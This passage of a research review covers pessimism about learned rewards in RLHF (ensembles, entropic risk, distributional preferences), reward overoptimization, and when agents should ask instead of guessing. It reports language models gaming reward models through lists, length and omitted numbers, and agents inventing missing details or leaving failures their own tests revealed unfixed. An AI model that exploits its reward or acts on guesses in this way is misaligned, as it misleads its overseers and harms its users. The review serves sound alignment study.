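For signal temporal logic, where the translator was wrong 48% of the time, the method accepted 34.7% of formulas at this budget. Up to 29% of the accepted formulas could be wrong without the method exceeding its 10% budget. That figure is probably more relevant to an owner who sees only the formulas that the robot acts on. For linear temporal logic, where error rates were between 50% and 65%, the method accepted no formulas. Accepting none satisfies any budget, so a risk figure is hard to interpret without the acceptance rate.

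These results don't show that *ConformalNL2LTL* is the better approach, because the translators and instructions differed. Wang and colleagues' benchmark also includes 114 instructions that appear with conflicting reference formulas. The right formula for those instructions can't be determined from any score based on the instruction and its translation.

Wang and colleagues also screen out instructions that look unlike the calibration examples. When they calibrated on medium-difficulty instructions and tested on the hardest, the screen lowered the rate of accepted errors from 12.3% to 7.6%. When they calibrated on the hardest instructions and tested on medium ones, the rate was 15.1% with or without the screen, because the medium instructions didn't look unusual.

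### What the threshold leaves out

Most of *ConformalNL2LTL*'s mistakes were misplaced parentheses. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", the model produced a formula that requires the robot to be at the monument from the first moment on. If the robot starts anywhere else, the planner finds no valid plan, and nobody is harmed. Another instruction was to fetch a bottle but never enter the living room. If the translator dropped the second half, the planner would still find a route, but it might go through the living room. Each mistake counts as one failure.

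A sensible threshold therefore depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. In the original table of red tiles, the edge has a higher expected value than the detour as long as C's probability is below 25% (keeping A twice as probable as B). A designer who trusted those values could require 75% confidence that the edge is acceptable. If driving along the edge did 1,000 points of damage under C instead of 10, that limit would fall to 0.27%, and the designer should require about 99.7% confidence. A designer who uses 90% for every task treats all violations as about equally serious relative to the value lost by avoiding them. CVaR avoids this by averaging over the tail, but it requires values that are comparable across objectives.

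Designers who lack such values can still set separate thresholds for separate harms, such as a 99.9% chance of protecting fragile floors and an 80% chance of delivering parcels on time. But the chance of meeting every requirement can be much lower than the chance of meeting each one. If a robot meets each of five independent requirements with probability 95%, it meets all five with probability 77%. Varagapriya, Singh and Lisser (2025), in *Convex Approximations of Random Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, instead set one probability for meeting all the limits together. Even checking whether a given policy does so is NP-hard in general. They therefore solve easier problems that bound the best achievable cost from above and below, using only facts such as the means and ranges of the uncertain costs. The gap between the bounds shows how much worse than optimal the resulting policy could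 be.

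## Does pessimism about a learned reward help language models?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the main method for making language models behave as people want, is also a form of planning for an inferred objective. The plan is a written answer, and the objective is a reward model, a neural network that predicts how much people would like the answer.

Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward network learns to make their choices probable under the choice formula from Jeon and colleagues. Training normally produces one best-fitting reward and no posterior, so a system that optimizes that reward follows the most-likely rule.

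Developers use the reward in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward. In reinforcement learning, developers train the model to give high-reward answers more often, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original model. KL divergence measures how far the model has moved. It is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

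Both methods favor answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose 100 answers are equally good, and the errors in their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The top-scoring answer is then overrated by about 2.5 points on average. The problem gets worse if some answers are unlike anything the annotators compared, because the reward model's errors on those can be much larger. As n grows, the selected answers often improve at first and then get worse, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimization. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes a simple case in which one answer has a slightly higher estimated reward than another, but the estimate is much less certain. Standard training still favors that answer because it ignores the uncertainty.

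Testing reward models on ordinary answers gives little warning of how often they will disagree about which answer is best. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds. The models' accuracy on held-out comparisons was nearly identical, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on both summaries and dialogue.

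### Combining several reward models

This disagreement is useful, because a group of reward models trained with different seeds (an ensemble) can serve as a rough sample from the posterior. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn the scores into one reward:

- **Mean:** the average score, as in the expected-value rule.
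- **Minimum:** the lowest score, which is the worst-case rule applied to one answer at a time.
- **Variance penalty:** the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores.

Suppose five reward models score two answers. Four of them love the first answer and one objects, while all five mildly like the second.

| Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4, −2 | 2.8 | −2 | −0.08 |
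| 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 1.8 | 1 | 1.72 |

The mean favours the first answer, and both cautious rules favour the second.

The cautious rules work only if the reward models share a zero point for each prompt, which comparisons cannot establish. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small training penalty that pushes the sum of the two rewards in each comparison towards zero.

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled the comparisons used to train much smaller reward models, then scored the answers those models selected. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

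With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 30%, and by up to about 75% with flipped labels. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization with or without flipped labels, but the mean did when labels were flipped. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization and, when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01, prevented it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which significantly reduced performance.

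Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with real human annotations. They used their largest reward models to pick the best of several summaries of Reddit posts, and a still larger one to measure how often the pick beat a summary from the starting model. The win rate was 85.3% for a single reward model, 87.3% for the mean of five that shared their pretraining, and 90% for the mean of five with separate pretraining. The rule for combining the five scores made little difference, though the mean was usually at or near the top and the minimum was worse overall. Most of the benefit in this test came from averaging out independent mistakes, and caution added little.

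Pretraining each reward model in an ensemble separately takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that a single network with three output layers performed about as well as three full reward models. But the three outputs share almost all of the network, so they probably have more mistakes in common than separate models would.

### When every reward model makes the same mistake

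Even separately pretrained reward models shared blind spots. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five ways reinforcement learning exploited the whole ensemble. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, roughly half of the language model's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

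None of the three rules corrects errors that all the reward models share. If all five models overrate lists by 2 points, the mean and the minimum both rise by 2 and the variance doesn't change. Models in an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline cases similar to their training data. Far from that data, they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and their agreement then makes the reward estimate look more certain than it is.

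*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a formal version of this result for averaging. As an ensemble of reward models grows, a language model trained on the ensemble's mean approaches the best language model for the average of all the reward models the ensemble could contain. That average is the true reward if the reward models' errors cancel, but if they share a bias, adding more of them makes the language model more reliably approach the best one for a biased reward. The delivery robot has the same problem when its list of candidate objectives stops at B.

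### One formula for the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that the three rules are versions of one formula. Let p be the agent's probability distribution over an answer's true reward r. An adversary replaces p with another distribution, Q, to make the average reward low, but pays a price for departing from p:

score = min over Q of ( E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) )

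Unlike the adversary behind CVaR, this one has no fixed limit on how much it can raise any probability, but larger changes incur a larger penalty.

To find the minimum, let Q* be the distribution that multiplies p(r) by exp(−r/β) and divides by Z = E_p[exp(−r/β)], so that the probabilities still sum to one. Q* gives extra weight to low rewards. Substituting it into the definition of KL divergence gives, for every Q,

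E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log Z

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when Q = Q*. The adversary's best choice is therefore Q*, and the score is

−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

This is entropic risk, which the PG-BROIL researchers had tried as a smooth alternative to CVaR. When β is very large, the adversary can't afford to change p, and the score is the mean. As β approaches zero, changes become free, and the score approaches the minimum. If p is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then E[exp(−r/β)] = exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the score is exactly

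μ − σ²/(2β)

which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

Suppose β = 0.5. An answer with mean 2 and variance 1 scores 2 − 1 = 1. An answer with mean 1.8 and variance 0.25 scores 1.8 − 0.25 = 1.55, so the system picks it despite its lower mean.

When p is not a bell curve, the variance penalty is only an approximation and can be too large or too small. For the scores 4, 4, 4, 4 and −2 with β = 0.5, the penalised score is −2.96, lower than any of the five reward models' scores, while the exact formula gives −1.2. For the red tiles, the delivery robot using the exact formula waits when β is below about 0.9, takes the detour up to about 11.5, and drives along the edge above that. With the variance penalty, it already drives along the edge at β = 10, because the penalty doesn't fully account for the rare, severe loss under C.

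Uncertainty about a reward leads to the pessimistic version only if the designer also wants protection against a wrong reward. Hahami and colleagues also derived a version with the signs reversed, β log E[exp(r/β)], from a Bayesian model in which an answer's probability of being optimal grows exponentially with its reward. In this version, uncertainty raises an answer's score, so the answer with mean 2 and variance 1 scores 3.

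The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. It suggests using the same β for the adversary and for the KL penalty in training, so that the designer would not have to choose λ. It acknowledges, however, that the two settings have different purposes. With this choice, Coste and colleagues' KL penalty of 0.01 would imply λ = 50, but λ = 0.5 worked best in their best-of-n tests.

The formula also needs a variance that reflects how wrong the reward could be. With five reward models, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71% of its true value, and reducing this to 10% would take about 200 models. Standard training also gives a near tie and an overwhelming preference the same label, which makes the probabilities it produces less reliable. Hahami and colleagues recommend recording how confident annotators are and training with a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities,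 but better labels would not reveal a mistake that every reward model shares.

### Ignorance and disagreement

A reward model's estimates can be uncertain because it was trained on too little data about what people want, or because people want different things. More data reduces only the first kind of uncertainty.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant makes an answer 1 point worse for 80% of users and 10 points better for the other 20%. The average effect is +1.2 points, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out. The paper proves that standard training ranks answers by their Borda count, or how often they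 win comparisons, so the chatbot learns not to mention the grant.

Their alternative, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a distribution of rewards instead of a single number. One version uses a bell curve, and the other (categorical) assigns probabilities to evenly spaced values. The spread represents disagreement in the annotations and remains even with unlimited data. A cautious system can then rank answers by a low quantile of their reward distributions, here the value at risk at the 99% level.

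They tested this on a dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward model had no information about which criterion was used for each choice. They measured how often it scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts written to defeat a chatbot's safeguards, and how often its rankings matched annotators' judgments of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

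Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, ran the same test on two other methods, their own POPL and the fast Bayesian sampler from Brown, Coleman and colleagues. The sampler assumes that all the comparisons come from a single objective. POPL searches for a varied set of reward functions that each satisfy a different combination of preferences. For both methods, the cautious score was the 10th percentile across the set of reward functions.

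| Method | Prefers harmful answer: average → low quantile | Helpfulness accuracy: average → low quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional, categorical | 32.1% → 13.4% | 66.2% → 66.2% |
| Distributional, bell curve | 30.5% → 20.3% | 68.4% → 66.4% |
| Bayesian, one objective | 28.3% → 27.8% | 67.5% → 50.4% |
| POPL | 17.6% → 15.0% | 66.1% → 65.7% |

A standard reward model trained on the same mixed data rated the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. This is a fairer baseline for the distributional methods than their own averages. Compared with this baseline, using the low quantile still cut the rate by about half in the categorical version and by a fifth in the bell-curve version. But these results are only for reward models, and neither group trained a chatbot on them to see what it would write.

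Pessimism can fail when it is applied to the wrong kind of uncertainty, as it did with the Bayesian sampler. The sampler's posterior represents uncertainty about a single compromise between helpfulness and harmlessness, so using its low percentile gave almost no protection against harmful answers. Accuracy on helpfulness also fell to about chance.

The effect of caution about disagreement also depends on which option is assigned a value of zero. Suppose the chatbot measures each group's values relative to leaving the grant out. Leaving it out is then worth 0 and mentioning it is worth −1 or +10, depending on the group, so a low quantile favours leaving it out. If the chatbot instead measures values relative to mentioning the grant, mentioning it is worth 0 and leaving it out is worth +1 or −10, so the low quantile favours mentioning it.

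### Bad answers and wrong rewards

Some methods called risk-averse RLHF address uncertainty about outcomes rather than uncertainty about the reward. A language model answers the same prompt differently each time, so it can score well on average and still occasionally give a harmful answer. These methods maximize CVaR over the sampled answers and assume that a single reward model is correct.

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that takes the size of the tail as an input, so a user can choose how cautious it should be. On a safety benchmark where higher scores are safer, its worst 20% of answers averaged 8.54. An earlier method reached 8.48 when trained on the worst 10% of answers, but only 5.57 when trained on the worst 90%, which is close to training on the ordinary average. The main experiments used a model with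 only 70 million parameters.

The tail contains the answers that the reward model scores lowest. If the reward model mistakenly gives high scores to a harmful kind of answer, those answers are not in the tail, and training may make them more common. The researchers acknowledge that reward hacking remains possible. Guarding against a wrong reward requires several candidate rewards, or some other sign that the score for a particular answer is unreliable.

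### Pessimistic rewards against plain ones

Two recent experiments compared a pessimistic reward with the same reward without pessimism. Both used language models much smaller than today's leading ones.

The first study, *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025), used data from 1,500 annotators to build a reward model that allows for differences in how reliable people are. It used statistical theory to calculate a confidence interval for each score. Its pessimistic best-of-n rule picks the answer whose interval has the highest lower bound. The study generated 128 answers to each of 805 prompts and used a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model to evaluate the picks.

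| n | Plain reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

The lower bound did better at every n, but only by about 1% to 2%. It did not stop overoptimization, since the judge's score fell by 17% under both rules from n = 40 to n = 128. The researchers also added the lower bound to three other variants of best-of-n, and across all 20 comparisons it did better in 17 and worse in 3.

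A likely reason for the small gain is that the intervals account for limited data but not for errors in the reward model's form. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes reward hacking as a problem of deciding with a misspecified model, which can fit the observed comparisons well and still fail as a target for optimization. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports that discounting rewards on which models or annotators disagree reduced reward-hacking incidents by up to 93.6%. But those tests used grid worlds, simulated robots and artificial annotators, and the method assumes that larger errors come with greater disagreement, which was not true of the shared preference for lists.

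Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead measured how unusual each answer was. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network's prediction error is larger on unusual answers, so they subtracted it from the reward. This method can detect an unusual answer even if every reward model would approve of it.

They sampled answers from a 3-billion-parameter model and checked whether the selected answer was correct, which is a better test than scoring it with another reward model. The prediction network was trained only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

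| Benchmark | Plain reward, best n | Plain reward, n = 512 | Reward minus penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On all three benchmarks, the penalty recovered much of the accuracy lost with the plain reward at n = 512. The penalty had to be strong, since a light one raised accuracy on GSM8K by only about 1 point. On BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning problems, accuracy under the combined rule still fell from a peak of 18.5% to 11.0%.

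On GSM8K, picking the most typical answer and ignoring the reward (last column) did almost as well as combining the penalty with the reward. On the other two benchmarks it did better, so including the reward model made the results worse there. The experiment is strong evidence that avoiding strange answers can help when the reward is poor, but weaker evidence for combining the penalty with the reward. Typicality is also a limited guide to quality, because if a language model usually makes the same mistake on a problem, the penalty counts against the rare correct solution.

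## When should the agent ask instead of hedging?

If the red tiles are harmless, a cautious delivery robot loses 5 points on every trip by taking the detour, and under the worst-case rule it never delivers the parcel. Asking the owner one question could end these losses. It would also help with the objection that cautious robots avoid good things they have never seen, because the robot could ask about a strange floor instead of avoiding it forever. But questions take up people's time, and answers can be late or wrong, so the agent needs a way to decide whether a question is worth asking.

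### What an answer is worth

Decision theorists worked out the standard method in the 1960s. The value of information (VoI) is the expected value of the best plan after hearing the answer, minus the expected value of the best plan without it:

VoI(q) = Σ P(y) · V(b_y) − V(b)

Here b is the agent's current posterior, b_y is its posterior after hearing answer y to question q, and V is the expected value of the best plan. If an expected-value planner interprets answers correctly, hearing one never lowers V when averaged over the possible answers, because the planner can keep its old plan.

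A full answer from the owner is worth 2.2 points, the same as the sign beside the tiles. An owner who is busy may answer only one yes-or-no question:

| Question about the red tiles | Plan after "yes" | Plan after "no" | Value of the answer | Information in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are they harmless? (A) | Shortcut | Detour | 1.4 | 0.97 bits |
| Are they mildly bad to drive on? (B) | Edge | Edge | 0 | 0.88 bits |
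| Are they disastrous to drive on? (C) | Wait | Shortcut | 1.3 | 0.47 bits |

Asking about A is the best choice, slightly better than asking about C, the catastrophe. It gives the robot a 60% chance of gaining 2 points by switching to the shortcut, plus a small gain when the answer is "no". Asking about C gives it a 10% chance of avoiding 10 points of damage, plus a small gain from taking the shortcut when the answer is "no". Asking about B gains the robot nothing because it drives along the edge whatever the owner says.

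### Extreme caution can make questions look worthless

A robot that follows the worst-case rule waits, which guarantees a value of 0. Suppose it also judges each question by its worst possible answer. If it asks about C and the owner says "yes", it still waits and gets 0. Asking has no benefit by this measure, so the robot won't ask if there is even a tiny penalty for doing so. The same is true of the other questions, since each has an answer that leaves C possible.

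A worst-case planner has a reason to ask when every possible answer would reveal a good route. For example, this happens if the owner minds exactly one of two colors and the robot could take a route over either.

The robot can also be cautious about objectives while averaging over answers. If the answer to the question about C is "no", which the robot expects with probability 0.9, the best guaranteed value is 7, from the edge. By this measure the question is worth 6.3 points, compared with 6.0 for the question about A. So a cautious planner may gain more from a question than an expected-value planner would, and may prefer to ask about the catastrophe.

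Minimax regret gives a reason to ask even when the planner considers only the worst answer. Without asking, the robot's largest regret is 5, from the detour. After a question about either A or C, it can choose a plan with a largest regret of at most 2. (These figures ignore plans that randomize.)

Regan and Boutilier used minimax regret to choose questions of the form "Is the reward for this action in this state at least b?" For each state and action, they multiply the width of the reward's possible range by how often the current plan, or the adversary's rival plan, takes that action in that state. They then ask about the reward with the largest product and set b at the middle of its range, so either answer halves the range.

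In random problems with 50 unknown rewards, the method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. When it finished, 67.8% of the original uncertainty remained, measured by the total width of the ranges. Always asking about the widest range cut the uncertainty to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. In a larger problem about allocating computing resources between servers, the regret-based method asked about 12% of the 900 state-action pairs, while a version using the worst-case rule asked about 68%. The simulated users always answered correctly, so halving a range after an answer was safer than it would be with real people.

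### Asking where the current plan might fail

*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) uses value at risk to decide where a robot should ask for a demonstration. Its method, ActiveVaR, starts with the policy for the most likely reward. For each possible starting state, it calculates how much that policy would lose under each reward sampled from the posterior, then finds the loss that the policy stays below with, for example, 95% probability. The robot asks for a demonstration in the state where this figure is highest, updates its posterior and repeats. It stops when the highest figure falls below a limit the user has set, such as 5% of the best achievable value.

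Focusing on loss prevents some pointless questions. In one small grid, every route from the right-hand side crossed a blue square. An older method, which queries the human where the best action is most uncertain, made two queries about that side. ActiveVaR made only one, because no answer about blue squares could improve a route that has to cross one.

In a grid with few informative starting states, random questions needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst loss below 0.01. When the questions asked a person to mark the good and bad parts of a trajectory, a method that maximizes information learned somewhat more per question than ActiveVaR, but it took about 866 seconds to choose each question, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR.

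ActiveVaR's stopping rule is useful because it gives the robot a criterion for starting work. But errors in the posterior affect the estimated loss that the rule relies on. If the posterior gives the mosaic no probability, that estimate may fall below the limit before anyone has mentioned the red tiles.

### Asking for the most informative answer

Many methods instead choose the question expected to reduce uncertainty about the objective the most. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) applies this to reward design. Ordinary inverse reward design learns which behavior the designer considers best in the training environment. The active method has the designer pick the best of a few candidate reward functions at a time, so it can also learn how the designer ranks inferior behaviors.

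In one example, Alice is training an assistant to buy flights. The best flight in training is a $7 nonstop, which doesn't show how much she dislikes flying overnight. The assistant therefore asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would lead it to buy a cheaper overnight flight and one that would lead it to buy an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants, but her choice of the $8 flight shows that she would pay extra to avoid flying overnight.

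The score for a question is

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | true reward)]

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term favors questions whose answers are hard to predict. The second subtracts any unpredictability that would remain even if the agent knew the true reward, as when the designer likes two options equally and picks one at random.

The researchers simulated designers choosing flights and navigating a grid. They asked 20 questions per experiment, then planned with the posterior mean in 100 new environments. After as few as five questions, small random questions led to less regret than repeatedly applying ordinary inverse reward design. Choosing questions for information gain reduced regret substantially further.

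Information gain can favor a question that doesn't help with the current task. When answers are error-free, it equals the number of bits in the last column of the table. The question about B therefore scores almost twice as high as the question about C, although the answer about B can't change the robot's plan in the lobby. Information gain makes more sense when the robot will face many future tasks that nobody can list, because an answer that is useless for this task may matter for a later one.

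Mindermann and colleagues' method can't learn about features missing from the training environment, so a natural remedy is to ask about new environments. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), He and Dragan have the robot propose the test environment expected to reveal the most about the true reward. The designer then revises the reward until the robot behaves well there too. The delivery robot, for example, could propose a simulated lobby with red tiles before it encounters real ones.

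The researchers tested this method on a simulated car merging into the leftmost lane. With simulated designers, it led to less regret than choosing environments at random or choosing the most crowded roads. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, including a nearly empty road where the current reward made the car crash. In a study with 14 robotics experts from the researchers' own institution, the resulting rewards also led to the fewest violations, counted across seven types such as collisions and driving off the road. The method can only choose from a collection of environments it is given, so the robot can't propose one with red tiles unless someone has put them in the simulator.

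### Questions about temporal logic formulas

When the candidates are formulas, the robot can ask by performing the task and letting a teacher judge the result. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, the robot chooses the performance whose probability of being acceptable is closest to one half. In the earlier example with the plate and the bowl, placing the two in order satisfies both formulas, so the teacher's approval would not distinguish them. The robot instead places only the bowl, which is acceptable with probability 0.7, and the teacher's judgment shows which formula is right.

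In simulations, the robot started with two demonstrations, then either asked one to six questions or received the same number of extra demonstrations, with 200 random tasks for each number. Asking questions brought its posterior closer to the true formula than extra demonstrations did, and the advantage grew with the number of questions. Both approaches left the robot about equally confident.

The researchers then had 27 people teach a robot arm to set a table, 15 in person and 12 remotely. Each gave two demonstrations and judged three of the robot's attempts. The robot then set the table three times for each person without a mistake, although its most likely formula was exactly right for only 16 of the 27. The study had no group that taught by demonstration alone, so it shows that the method works with real people but not how much the questions contributed.

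Asking by acting is suitable only where mistakes do little harm. In the lobby, the shortcut satisfies the true formula with probability 0.6, which is closer to one half than any other plan. So a robot using this method would drive across the middle of what may be a fragile mosaic to see whether the owner objects. It should describe the route or show it in a simulation instead.

### When asking fails

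A question is worth asking only if the value of the answer outweighs the burden of the interruption. Preferences usually last, so one answer can help many times. If the robot crosses the lobby on a thousand nights, a complete answer is worth about 2,200 points, and one interruption is easy to justify.

If the owner gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, perhaps by misunderstanding which tiles the robot means, the value of asking about C falls from 1.3 to 0.55 points. After a "yes", the probability of C is only 0.5, so the robot takes the detour instead of waiting. The robot should also allow for errors when it updates its posterior, since otherwise one mistaken "no" would rule out C permanently.

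Some decisions can't wait for an answer. A car approaching an unfamiliar object has to slow down or change lanes before anyone can reply. A delivery robot working at night can take a detour now and ask in the morning. Liampas combined hedging and asking by having the robot store the environments it meets and ask about a batch of them later.

The problem is harder when the true objective isn't among the candidates. Mindermann and colleagues tested a case where the true reward depended on combinations of features but the agent assumed each feature counted separately. After asking its questions, the agent was confident but still had high regret in new environments. More questions of the same kind can't fix this, because every answer only moves probability between wrong candidates. Letting the person reject all the options at least reveals the problem. *ConformalNL2LTL* allows this when it asks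 a user to choose the next symbol of a formula.

An overconfident posterior also leads to poor questions. Bajgar and colleagues let agents ask for up to 30 short demonstrations in random grid worlds, choosing starting states by information gain. Their method, QVIRL, did nearly as well as the slow, almost exact sampler. The overconfident method, AVRIL, did much worse and stopped improving after 10 questions. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task too large for that sampler, choosing questions with QVIRL, by either information gain or ActiveVaR, clearly outperformed asking random ones.

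### Do language-model agents ask at the right time?

Agents built on language models tend to guess when an instruction is unclear. *AgentAbstain* (2026) surveys earlier tests. In one, ten models asked too few clarifying questions, and the problem got worse as conversations went on. In another, agents invented missing details for software tools instead of asking for them.

Agents also seem to respond less than they should to the damage a mistake could do. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five agent setups on 69 families of tasks in running computer systems, based on real incidents, and varied how clear the goal was, how clearly the instruction identified its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. Agents acted on the wrong thing mainly because the target was unclear, and signs of greater possible damage had only a weak effect. An agent that accounted for the value of information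 would ask more readily when a mistake could do more harm.

The value of asking also depends on timing. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* that, in long tasks, clarifying the goal helped only within about the first 10% of the work, while supplying missing input data could still help about halfway through. In 300 sessions where agents chose when to ask, questions about goals came far too late, and one leading model never asked anything.

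Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, gave language models an explicit rule for deciding when to ask. The model estimates the probability of each thing the user might want, considers the possible answers to each question, and asks only if the expected benefit exceeds a set penalty. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, on a mix of guessing animals and diagnosing diseases, where a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. Scores include the penalty for questions.

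| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (ask until 90% confident) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (always ask five questions) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (ask until 50% confident) |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never ask) |

The alternatives had an advantage because the researchers tried nine settings and reported the best one for each penalty for asking. Still, the value-of-information rule should have matched "never ask" when the penalty was high. Its estimates depend on the model's probabilities, which were less accurate for diagnosis, and the model probably overestimated how much information the answers would provide. The designer also has to put the user's time on the same scale as the outcome, which is hard when one possible outcome is a ruined mosaic.

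Other researchers train models to ask better questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct final answer. This should discourage generic, safe questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes models' tendency to ask such questions to training that never rewards reducing uncertainty. Rewarding a more probable correct answer or reduced uncertainty does not by itself account for how much harm a wrong guess would do.

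According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that its deployed coding agent, Claude Code, stops to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. This doesn't establish whether it asks the questions that matter most.

Sometimes the user doesn't know the answer either. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a user whose online checkout keeps timing out and who asks an agent to add a way to retry payments. The payment records show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so a simple retry would charge those customers twice. The user hasn't noticed this, so the agent has to find it in the records.

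The researchers built 64 software and research tasks of this kind. Eight leading models completed 61% to 83% of them when given every requirement, but their success rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when they got only the user's partial instruction. The models could question a simulated user, but that user also lacked some of the requirements. Telling the models to treat the instruction as evidence rather than a complete specification helped them meet more requirements, but most of the gap remained. In 21 of the 100 failed attempts the researchers examined, a test the agent ran showed the problem, but the agent never fixed it.
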